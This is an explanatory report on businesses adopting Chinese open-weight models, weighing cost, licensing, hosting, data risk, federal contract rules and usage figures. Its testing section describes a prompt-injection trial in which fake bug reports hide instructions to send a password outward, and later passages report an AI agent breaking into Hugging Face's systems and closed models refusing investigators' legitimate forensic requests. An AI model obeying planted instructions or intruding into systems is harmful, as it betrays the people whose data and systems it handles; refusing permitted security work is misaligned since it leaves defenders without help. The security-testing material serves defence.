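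The coding agent sends much of the same code again at every step, and sellers often charge less for input they have recently processed. Artificial Analysis puts Xiaomi's discount at 99 per cent. If nine-tenths of two billion input tokens were repeats, the input would cost about $95 instead of $870.

Xiaomi's service is cheap, but Norbeck would have to send Xiaomi every service report. Chinese law could require Xiaomi to hand over the reports, and Anthropic has accused the company of passing users' conversations to Claude. China's commerce ministry has said American officials' distillation charges have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026). Norbeck can't check either side's account. Because its reports contain customers' names and details of their factories, Norbeck rules out Xiaomi's service for both jobs.

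Self-hosting keeps the data in-house but needs a large server. At one byte each, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 1.02 trillion weights take up about one terabyte of memory, not counting working space for the text. The vLLM project's guide to MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which is the same size, calls for eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Each has 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves about 100 for working space. Dell's page for the same model lists a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have roughly twice as much memory.

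If each H200 costs $3 an hour to rent, eight cost about $4,000 a week or $17,000 a month. If Norbeck rents them for a week and pays an engineer $3,000 to set them up, the job costs about $7,000, the same as on GPT-6.1 Sol. At this volume, self-hosting gives Norbeck privacy but doesn't save it any money. Renting a server all year would be cheaper than using Xiaomi's service only if Norbeck had more than 15 times as much work every month, and one server might not keep up with that.

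Using a host outside China is a middle option. Some hosts give discounts for work that isn't urgent, such as work on old reports. Doubleword sells MiMo-V2.5-Pro for about what Xiaomi charges for the newer model, and halves that price for customers who can wait 24 hours.

Mistakes can cost more than the model does. If a clerk paid $30 an hour needs five minutes to find and refile each misfiled report, every percentage point of errors gives Norbeck 333 hours of extra work, which costs about $10,000. That is more than the difference in price between MiMo on Xiaomi's service and GPT-6.1 Sol.

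### Licence conditions

MiMo's MIT licence allows both jobs. Xiaomi confirmed, when it released the V2.5 series under the same licence, that companies need no extra permission.

Kimi K3's licence is more complicated. It keeps Kimi K2's rule about displaying the model's name, and Moonshot AI has added one for companies that sell access to models, as Willison points out. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it meets both of these conditions:

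- The company or an affiliate gives outsiders access to a language model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data.
- The company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.

The $20 million threshold counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. A cloud company with sales of $25 million would need an agreement even if it expected to earn only $10,000 from K3. A company that builds K3 into one feature of an app wouldn't need an agreement, and neither would a company that only passes requests to someone else's copy.

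The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cites Reuters. The companies had not reached a deal at the time. A host that gives up 30 per cent has to charge $14.29 to keep $10, so the clause could raise prices even for customers who never deal with Moonshot.

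Norbeck doesn't sell access to models, so it could use Kimi K3 without an agreement. If a sister company sold such access, Norbeck would have to rely on the licence's exemption for internal use, which applies only if outsiders don't receive the model's outputs. Sorting reports would qualify, but the coding agent might not, because customers would receive its code inside their pumps.

Adopters should read the licence that comes with the weights instead of relying on a host's description. Nvidia's page for K3 calls its licence a "Modified MIT License", a name Moonshot no longer uses. The model comes without a warranty under both the MIT licence and K3's, so Norbeck would have no claim against the developer if the model made an expensive mistake or infringed someone's rights.

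### Who is responsible for a hosted model

A cloud company may offer a model without having tested it. Microsoft said it had tested DeepSeek-R1 when it announced it would host the model. According to Just Security, Amazon and Google have never made a similar claim about any Chinese model, and Microsoft has since narrowed its own. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves customers to evaluate risk and safety.

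This division of work is partly reasonable, because Microsoft can't know whether a model will sort pump reports correctly. But a small customer can't do much of the security testing that Microsoft could do once for everyone. Since the developer also gives no warranty, the customer bears most of the risk from the model's behaviour.

The host is still responsible for what its contract promises, such as protecting data and keeping the service running. Norbeck should choose another host if one won't state in writing where it processes prompts, whether it keeps them, and which version of the model it runs and how that version is compressed. If the host has a revenue-sharing agreement with the developer, Norbeck should also ask what the host reports. Just Security points out that customers might never see the terms of such an agreement.

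### Testing the two uses

Norbeck decides to self-host MiMo for both trials. It downloads the weights from Xiaomi's official page, checks their hashes and opens them on an isolated machine. Even a popular repository needs these checks. A fake OpenAI repository was trending on Hugging Face before anyone found the malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*.

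Official instructions can also conflict with a company's security rules. The sample code on Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 turns on trust_remote_code, which lets a model's own Python files run. The vLLM guide to MiMo-V2.5-Pro called for a test build because the stable version didn't support the model yet, so a company that allows only stable software on its servers would have had to wait.

For the sorting test, two clerks agree on the right category for 1,000 reports. Before the test, Norbeck sets a limit of 4 per cent errors, which is how often its own clerks misfile reports. Suppose MiMo gets 20 wrong, or 2 per cent. With a sample of this size, its true error rate is probably between 1.3 and 3.1 per cent, so it passes. Even so, up to about 12,000 of the 400,000 reports could end up in the wrong folder.

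Norbeck should give smaller models the same test. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, which would cost about $500 a week to rent instead of $4,000. But if it got 35 of the 1,000 reports wrong, the extra errors would cost about $15,000 in clerks' time, and MiMo would still be the better choice.

The coding agent needs two tests. In the first, it tries to fix 100 bugs that Norbeck's programmers have already fixed. Norbeck has to delete those fixes from the project's history because MiMo tends to look for them. In the second, the company writes 200 fake bug reports containing hidden instructions to copy a dummy password to an outside address.

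Suppose the agent fixes 70 of the bugs, which would make it very useful, but obeys six of the 200 hidden instructions. At that 3 per cent rate, an attacker who sends 20 hostile reports has about a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even if the agent had obeyed none, its true rate could be as high as 1.5 per cent, and no test could rule out a hidden trigger.

### Why MiMo passes for one job and fails for the other

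Norbeck can limit the sorting model so tightly that its remaining faults hardly matter. The server can't start outside connections, and the model can read the reports but not change them. Hidden instructions in a report could at most cause the model to misfile that report or a few others, so Norbeck approves this use.

The coding agent is harder to limit, because much of its usefulness comes from its access. If Norbeck cuts off the internet, the agent can't download the software packages its code needs, so someone has to copy them by hand. If Norbeck keeps customers' bug reports away from it, a programmer has to rewrite each report before the agent can use it.

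Norbeck could also have a person approve every change. Suppose the agent proposes 200 changes a month and a programmer who costs $75 an hour takes half an hour to review each one. The reviews would cost $7,500 a month, far more than the agent's tokens would cost at Xiaomi's prices. Reviewers also miss things, especially when nearly every change they see is fine. A review also would not stop the agent from sending out a password while it works.

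Norbeck therefore rejects MiMo as an agent for the pump software. It could still approve a narrower use, such as running MiMo as an agent on a copy of one internal tool, with no access to passwords or the internet.

A closed American model wouldn't automatically pass either. The leading American models resisted hijacking better than Chinese ones in CAISI's tests, so an American model might do better on the fake bug reports. But Norbeck would have to send its private code to the model's developer or a cloud company, and someone would still have to review the changes.

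### How a federal contract changes the answer

Suppose Norbeck then wins a contract to supply pumps to the US Navy. Current law bars DeepSeek's models from Pentagon work. It doesn't name Xiaomi, but a pending Senate bill would add it. Norbeck should first read the contract, which may be stricter than the law.

Defence contracts also restrict how suppliers handle information. Just Security notes that SP 800-171, a NIST document on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, began as guidance and is now a condition of defence contracts. If Norbeck's service reports included protected Navy drawings, the server that sorted them would have to comply with SP 800-171 whichever model it ran. The simplest solution is to keep Navy documents out of the sorting job. MiMo could then sort the commercial reports, unless the contract forbade Chinese models throughout the company.

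Norbeck can't separate its code as easily, because the same control software runs in its commercial and Navy pumps. Even the narrower coding agent now looks risky. Just Security points out that code written for an ordinary business may later end up with a defence contractor. If Norbeck has already used MiMo to write code, it should record which changes came from the model, in case the Navy asks.

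The contract also makes gpt-oss-120b more attractive for sorting. MiMo's accuracy is still worth having for a single job that takes a week. But if Norbeck plans to sort new reports for years, it may prefer a few more errors to the risk of having to replace MiMo within 90 days of new Pentagon guidance.

### Monitoring and replacement

Once the sorting model is running, a clerk should check a sample of its work every week, and Norbeck should repeat the 1,000-report test whenever it updates the software. If the error rate goes above 4 per cent, the clerks take over until someone finds the cause. The firewall should also record any outside connection the server tries to open. Sorting doesn't require outside connections, so even one attempt is a reason to stop and investigate.

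A coding agent needs much closer supervision, because it can do harm within minutes. An AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. A company like Norbeck, whose IT staff may work only on weekdays, would have to pay for similar cover or switch the agent off on Friday evening.

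A replacement model has to fit the hardware as well as the task. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Interconnected, so Norbeck would need at least 12 H200 chips to hold it. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run it themselves because of the cost. A more realistic fallback for Norbeck is gpt-oss-120b, because the company already knows how well the model sorts reports.

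Norbeck should review its costs when it reviews the fallback, because prices change quickly. In July, Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 (Fortune, 2026). Three months later, it charged $10 for the stronger K3.1 Pro.

### Keeping an open model in reserve

An organisation that normally uses closed models may still want an open-weight one for emergencies. Hugging Face needed one during the July break-in, which turned out to involve an OpenAI agent. The agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, and investigators had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events.

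Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that closed models blocked investigators' requests, which contained real attack commands, because the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to reconstruct the attack, list the passwords and keys it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it.

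A security team could also avoid being locked out by applying in advance for a programme that lets it use a provider's models without the restrictive filters. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a "trusted access program" after the incident, The Record reported. But a small company might not qualify, and even if it did, it would still have to send its logs to an outside provider during an attack.

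Norbeck has already tested MiMo, so keeping it in reserve would cost little. The weights fit on an ordinary disk, and renting eight chips for three days would cost about $1,700. The company should arrange the rental in advance and keep a copy of the weights somewhere an intruder can't reach. It should also rehearse with a log that contains real attack commands, to find out whether MiMo will process it.

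## Whether official warnings change what companies use

Official warnings have not visibly slowed the use of Chinese models on the platforms that publish figures. Use grew after CAISI criticised DeepSeek in September 2025, and grew faster after news broke in July 2026 that the US government wanted to discourage companies from using Chinese AI. But these platforms probably serve few of the banks and defence suppliers that take official advice most seriously. Their figures also can't show how much faster use would have grown without the warnings.

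### What the usage figures count

Nobody has a complete count of the models companies use, so researchers rely on partial ones.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | One download can serve a whole company, while automated tests may fetch the same model thousands of times |
| Routed tokens | Text that passes through a service such as OpenRouter or Vercel's AI Gateway | It leaves out direct purchases and self-hosting, and a few heavy users can dominate |
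| Payments | Companies that pay certain suppliers | It rarely shows which model they use |
| Surveys | Managers' answers | Managers may not know which model is inside a product they buy |
| Named users | Companies that have spoken publicly | Companies that worry about criticism stay silent |

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. But downloads don't measure how much a model is used. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees may add only one to the total, while a programmer whose automated test downloads a small Qwen model 20 times a day adds 7,300 in a year. Models with fewer than ten billion weights also account for about three-quarters of downloads, so the totals are weak evidence about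 models as large as MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. Organisations that run large models themselves may prefer American ones, and official warnings could be one reason. Alternatively, people who want a large Chinese model may mostly use it through a hosting service, which needs to download it only once.

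OpenRouter and Vercel let programmers reach many companies' models through one connection. They attract customers who like to switch models, and their token counts weight those customers by how much text they process. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, counts customers instead. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that 6.1 per cent of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for platforms that serve open models in July 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January. In July, open-weight models also accounted for 36 per cent of Vercel's tokens. The two figures can both be right if a few companies use these models very heavily.

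Surveys have also given lower figures for the use of open models than token counts have. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American managers in late 2025 and estimated that open models did 11 per cent of companies' AI work. At the time, open models made up nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens.

Self-hosted use hardly appears in any of these counts. Thomson Reuters runs its retrained version of Qwen entirely on its own infrastructure, so none of that work passes through a routing service. If a company responded to a warning by moving from DeepSeek's online service to its own servers, the token count would fall even though the company still used DeepSeek's model.

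### Two figures that lost their context

In April 2026, Fedasiuk wrote that Chinese models had gone from 1 per cent of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025. These figures match those from a study of a single platform, OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese open models' weekly share of the platform's tokens was as low as 1.2 per cent in late 2024 and reached nearly 30 per cent "in some weeks", with an average of 13 per cent over the year.

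The figure of 30 per cent is probably too high even for OpenRouter at the end of 2025. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts open-weight models from all countries together at 31 per cent in the first week of December. The platform is much too small to represent worldwide use. It processed 5.4 trillion tokens that week, while Google reported in October that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion a month, or roughly 300 trillion a week.

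The second figure is open-weight models' 54 per cent share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway on August 25, 2026. Xinhua's *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, attributes it to unnamed press reports and adds that the share had hit a record 62 per cent on August 22. That was a Saturday, when office programmers probably send fewer requests to expensive closed models, which would raise the open-weight share. But the 54 per cent was typical of August, since Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, gives Vercel's figure for the whole month as 56 per cent.

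The label "open-weight" is misleading here. The share in Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers only four developers, all Chinese: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. It leaves out gpt-oss, Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo. According to an earlier edition of the index, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Vercel sorts these tokens by who serves the model. If Vercel counted August the same way, more than half of the gateway's tokens went to Chinese developers' own services. Using the models through those services carries the greatest risk to data.

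### Before and after the warnings

DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter began to fall in mid-2025, months before CAISI published its report, so the report did not start the decline. Early in the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, two DeepSeek models handled more than half of all open-model tokens on OpenRouter. By late 2025, no single model had more than a quarter. Much of the share DeepSeek lost went to other Chinese models, such as Qwen and Kimi K2. In January 2026, Chinese models had 72.7 per cent of the tokens that Lambert and Brand counted for OpenRouter's leading open models, and DeepSeek was still first with 31.1 per cent.

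OpenRouter usage is also a poor measure of the effects of American advice, because more than half of it comes from outside the United States.

The July 2026 reports are a better test because Vercel publishes monthly figures. In *CNBC*, a July 8 article for the technology site Engadget, Cooper (2026) relayed the news that the US government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI.

| Vercel's AI Gateway, 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
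|---|---|---|
| April | 11 per cent | Under 4 per cent |
| June | 29 per cent | Under 4 per cent |
| July | 36 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| August | 56 per cent | 14 per cent |

By October, open-weight models' share of tokens had passed 70 per cent, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Some of the August jump may come from a change in method, because Kitson puts April's share at 13 per cent and Vercel had earlier put it at 11. That change doesn't explain the rise from 29 per cent in June to 36 per cent in July. The gateway's total volume grew by 59 per cent in July, so open-weight tokens nearly doubled (1.59 × 36/29 = 1.97), while all other tokens grew by about 43 per cent.

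DeepSeek has attracted more official warnings than any other Chinese developer, and the Pentagon's ban names it. Its share of Vercel's tokens still rose from under 1 per cent in April to a quarter in July.

One of Xiaomi's models was also heavily used after warnings about the company. The Senate bill that would keep Xiaomi's models out of Pentagon work went to the full Senate in June, and Anthropic accused the company of distillation in September. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash was the third most used model on OpenRouter in the week of October 5 to 11. It processed 11.5 trillion tokens, about 7 per cent of the week's total.

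### Price, new models and agents

Companies had strong reasons to use more Chinese models in these months, whatever officials said, most obviously price. In July, an open-weight token on Vercel's gateway cost about a seventh as much as one from a leading closed developer. The previous winter, Xiaomi had offered its MiMo-V2-Flash model free for a limited time, which probably helped it reach 27.2 per cent of leading open models' tokens on OpenRouter in January.

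Between January and late November 2026, the average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84 per cent. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token，中国厂商包揽开源模型超八成用量* (2026) reports OpenRouter's estimate of the causes. Customers' moves to cheaper open-weight models account for 28 per cent of the fall, and lower launch prices for new models for only about 3 per cent. Another 33 per cent comes from heavier reuse of stored input, which costs much less than new input.

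New releases also make the comparison harder to interpret. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, eight days after Cooper's article. The two developers accounted for more than 90 per cent of July's growth in open-weight spending on Vercel. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before Kimi K3 came out.

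The spread of AI agents inflates token counts too, because agents resend so much text at every step. On OpenRouter in October, the average agent request used 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average human request. Suppose a company's staff send 100 requests to a closed model and its agents send five to DeepSeek. The staff would use 350,000 tokens and the agents 431,000, so DeepSeek would get 55 per cent of the company's tokens from fewer than 5 per cent of its requests. In late November, open-weight models handled 78 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

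These confounders allow only the weak causal claim that no warning had an effect large enough to outweigh those of price, new models and agents on these platforms. A warning could easily have had a smaller effect. If open-weight use would have reached 2.5 times its June level in July without a warning, but only doubled with one, the warning would have prevented a fifth of the use expected in July, and the chart would still show rapid growth.

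Researchers could better measure the effect of official warnings by comparing American customers with similar customers elsewhere, or Chinese open models with American ones at the same price. OpenRouter has each account's billing country, so it could make the first comparison. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Customers on Vercel's gateway could easily have left Chinese models, since they can switch with one line of code. In July, three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Customers evidently knew how to switch and chose to keep using DeepSeek.

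A binding order on an American model had a far clearer effect that summer. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access. The gateway carried none of the model's traffic for the rest of the month. When access resumed on July 1, daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using the model in July were new to it. The order worked at once because Anthropic controlled every copy of the model. DeepSeek lacks that control because it has published its models' weights.

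### How advice becomes company policy

A non-binding official warning can still change who gets the blame. A security manager who approves a Chinese model may save the company some money, but if something goes wrong, the manager has to explain why the company ignored the warning. Rejecting the model avoids that risk, and is easier when another model would do the job for about the same price.

Government purchasing can spread this caution much further. An agency turns advice into a contract term, and its main contractor puts the same term in its suppliers' contracts, as happened with NIST's guidance on sensitive information. Under the broader American rules on Huawei, federal contractors have had to declare since 2020 whether they use Huawei equipment anywhere in their business, even in work unrelated to the government. A contractor may find it simpler to remove a product everywhere than to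 keep track of two separate systems. Virginia, Texas and New York already have state-level bans on Chinese AI, according to Fedasiuk, so the same pressure could reach companies that never deal with the Pentagon.

Lawyers and auditors can then make the caution permanent. A lawyer adds a question about Chinese models to the supplier questionnaire, and an auditor later checks that somebody asked it. Insurers could do the same when they price cyber insurance, but there seems to be no public example of an insurer refusing to cover a company for using a Chinese model.

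The history of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, shows that companies sometimes act before the law requires it. In September 2017, the American retailer Best Buy stopped selling Kaspersky's software days before the US government told its agencies to remove it. In March 2022, Germany's cybersecurity agency advised against using Kaspersky, and the football club Eintracht Frankfurt quickly ended a sponsorship deal with the company. But Best Buy had other antivirus products to sell at similar prices. A company that would have to pay several times as much for a closed model has more reason to keep using an open-weight one despite a warning.

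### Companies that banned, kept or played down a Chinese model

Most documented company bans concern DeepSeek's app. Within days of the app's success in January 2025, the security company Netskope told Bloomberg that about half of its customers had blocked the site. Armis, another security company, said businesses with government ties were especially active in blocking it. Most governments had not yet acted, so these companies were responding more to news coverage and their own security staff than to official advice.

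Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app while hosting DeepSeek-R1 and selling customers access to it. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the ban was due to concerns about data stored in China and propaganda. The two decisions are consistent, since hosting the model itself lets Microsoft keep prompts away from DeepSeek.

Several companies have announced new uses of Chinese weights since the July 2026 reports. Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI, had built its product on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August it introduced Tenet, which it made by training Kimi K3 further. According to Nolan, Harvey says Tenet beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Law firms are cautious customers, and weeks earlier the US government had accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Harvey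 evidently thought the performance was worth the risk. The same month, Thomson Reuters announced that it would use its Qwen-based model for document-review work that had run on Claude.

Airbnb kept Qwen, and political pressure may have changed its public statements more than its software. In October 2025, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen and praised it as fast and cheap. Thirteen months later, after a letter from Congress, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", as AsiaOne reports. Both statements could be true, because Chesky was talking about customer service and the later statement covers the whole company.

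Anysphere didn't mention the Chinese model Kimi in its announcement when it launched Composer 2 for its coding tool Cursor in March 2026. A user found Kimi's name in Composer 2's technical label, and one of Anysphere's founders then acknowledged that leaving it out had been a mistake. The company may have feared criticism for using a Chinese model, or it may have wanted the credit for itself.

No company appears to have said publicly that it stopped running a Chinese open-weight model because of an official warning. That is weak evidence that none did. A company that replaces Qwen has little reason to announce it, whereas Harvey had a product to sell.

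### Would compulsory disclosure work?

The plan to make companies name the Chinese models they use will work only if customers care, or if companies fear that they will. Fedasiuk, who favours disclosure of where companies process data, compares such disclosure to nutrition labels and expects most price-sensitive users not to change what they use.

Nutrition labels have changed what manufacturers put in food more than what shoppers eat. A 2019 meta-analysis of 60 studies by Shangguan and colleagues found that labels cut people's calorie intake by about 7 per cent and the trans fat in manufacturers' products by about 64 per cent. A rule on Chinese models could have a similar effect, with a few well-known brands switching models before they had to post a notice. But food companies had affordable substitutes for trans fat, and laboratories can measure how much of it a biscuit contains, while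 nobody can reliably measure how much of a model came from Qwen.

Country-of-origin labels are a closer comparison. In 2009, American shops had to start labelling meat with the countries it came from. The economists Taylor and Tonsor compared grocery sales before and after the rule and found no detectable change in demand. Customers may care even less about the origin of the model behind a travel website's chat window, because they don't choose the model separately.

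Companies may also be unable to give a correct answer. A US law required companies to report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours. After the first reports in 2014, government auditors estimated that about two-thirds of the companies couldn't tell. Buyers of a tool like Composer 2 could face a similar difficulty.

Reuters describes the plan as a way to "name and shame" companies, which works best when few are named. In June, about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers already ran an open-weight model, though some of those models were American. If thousands of companies posted the same notice, most people would soon ignore it, as they do cookie banners.

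Disclosure would probably have more effect when businesses sell to other businesses. A hospital group buying software has staff who read suppliers' answers and can refuse to sign. Once they know a product contains Qwen, they can ask who hosts it and what data it receives. Some buyers would accept the answers, and others would ban Chinese models in the contract, even though the government had asked only for a notice.
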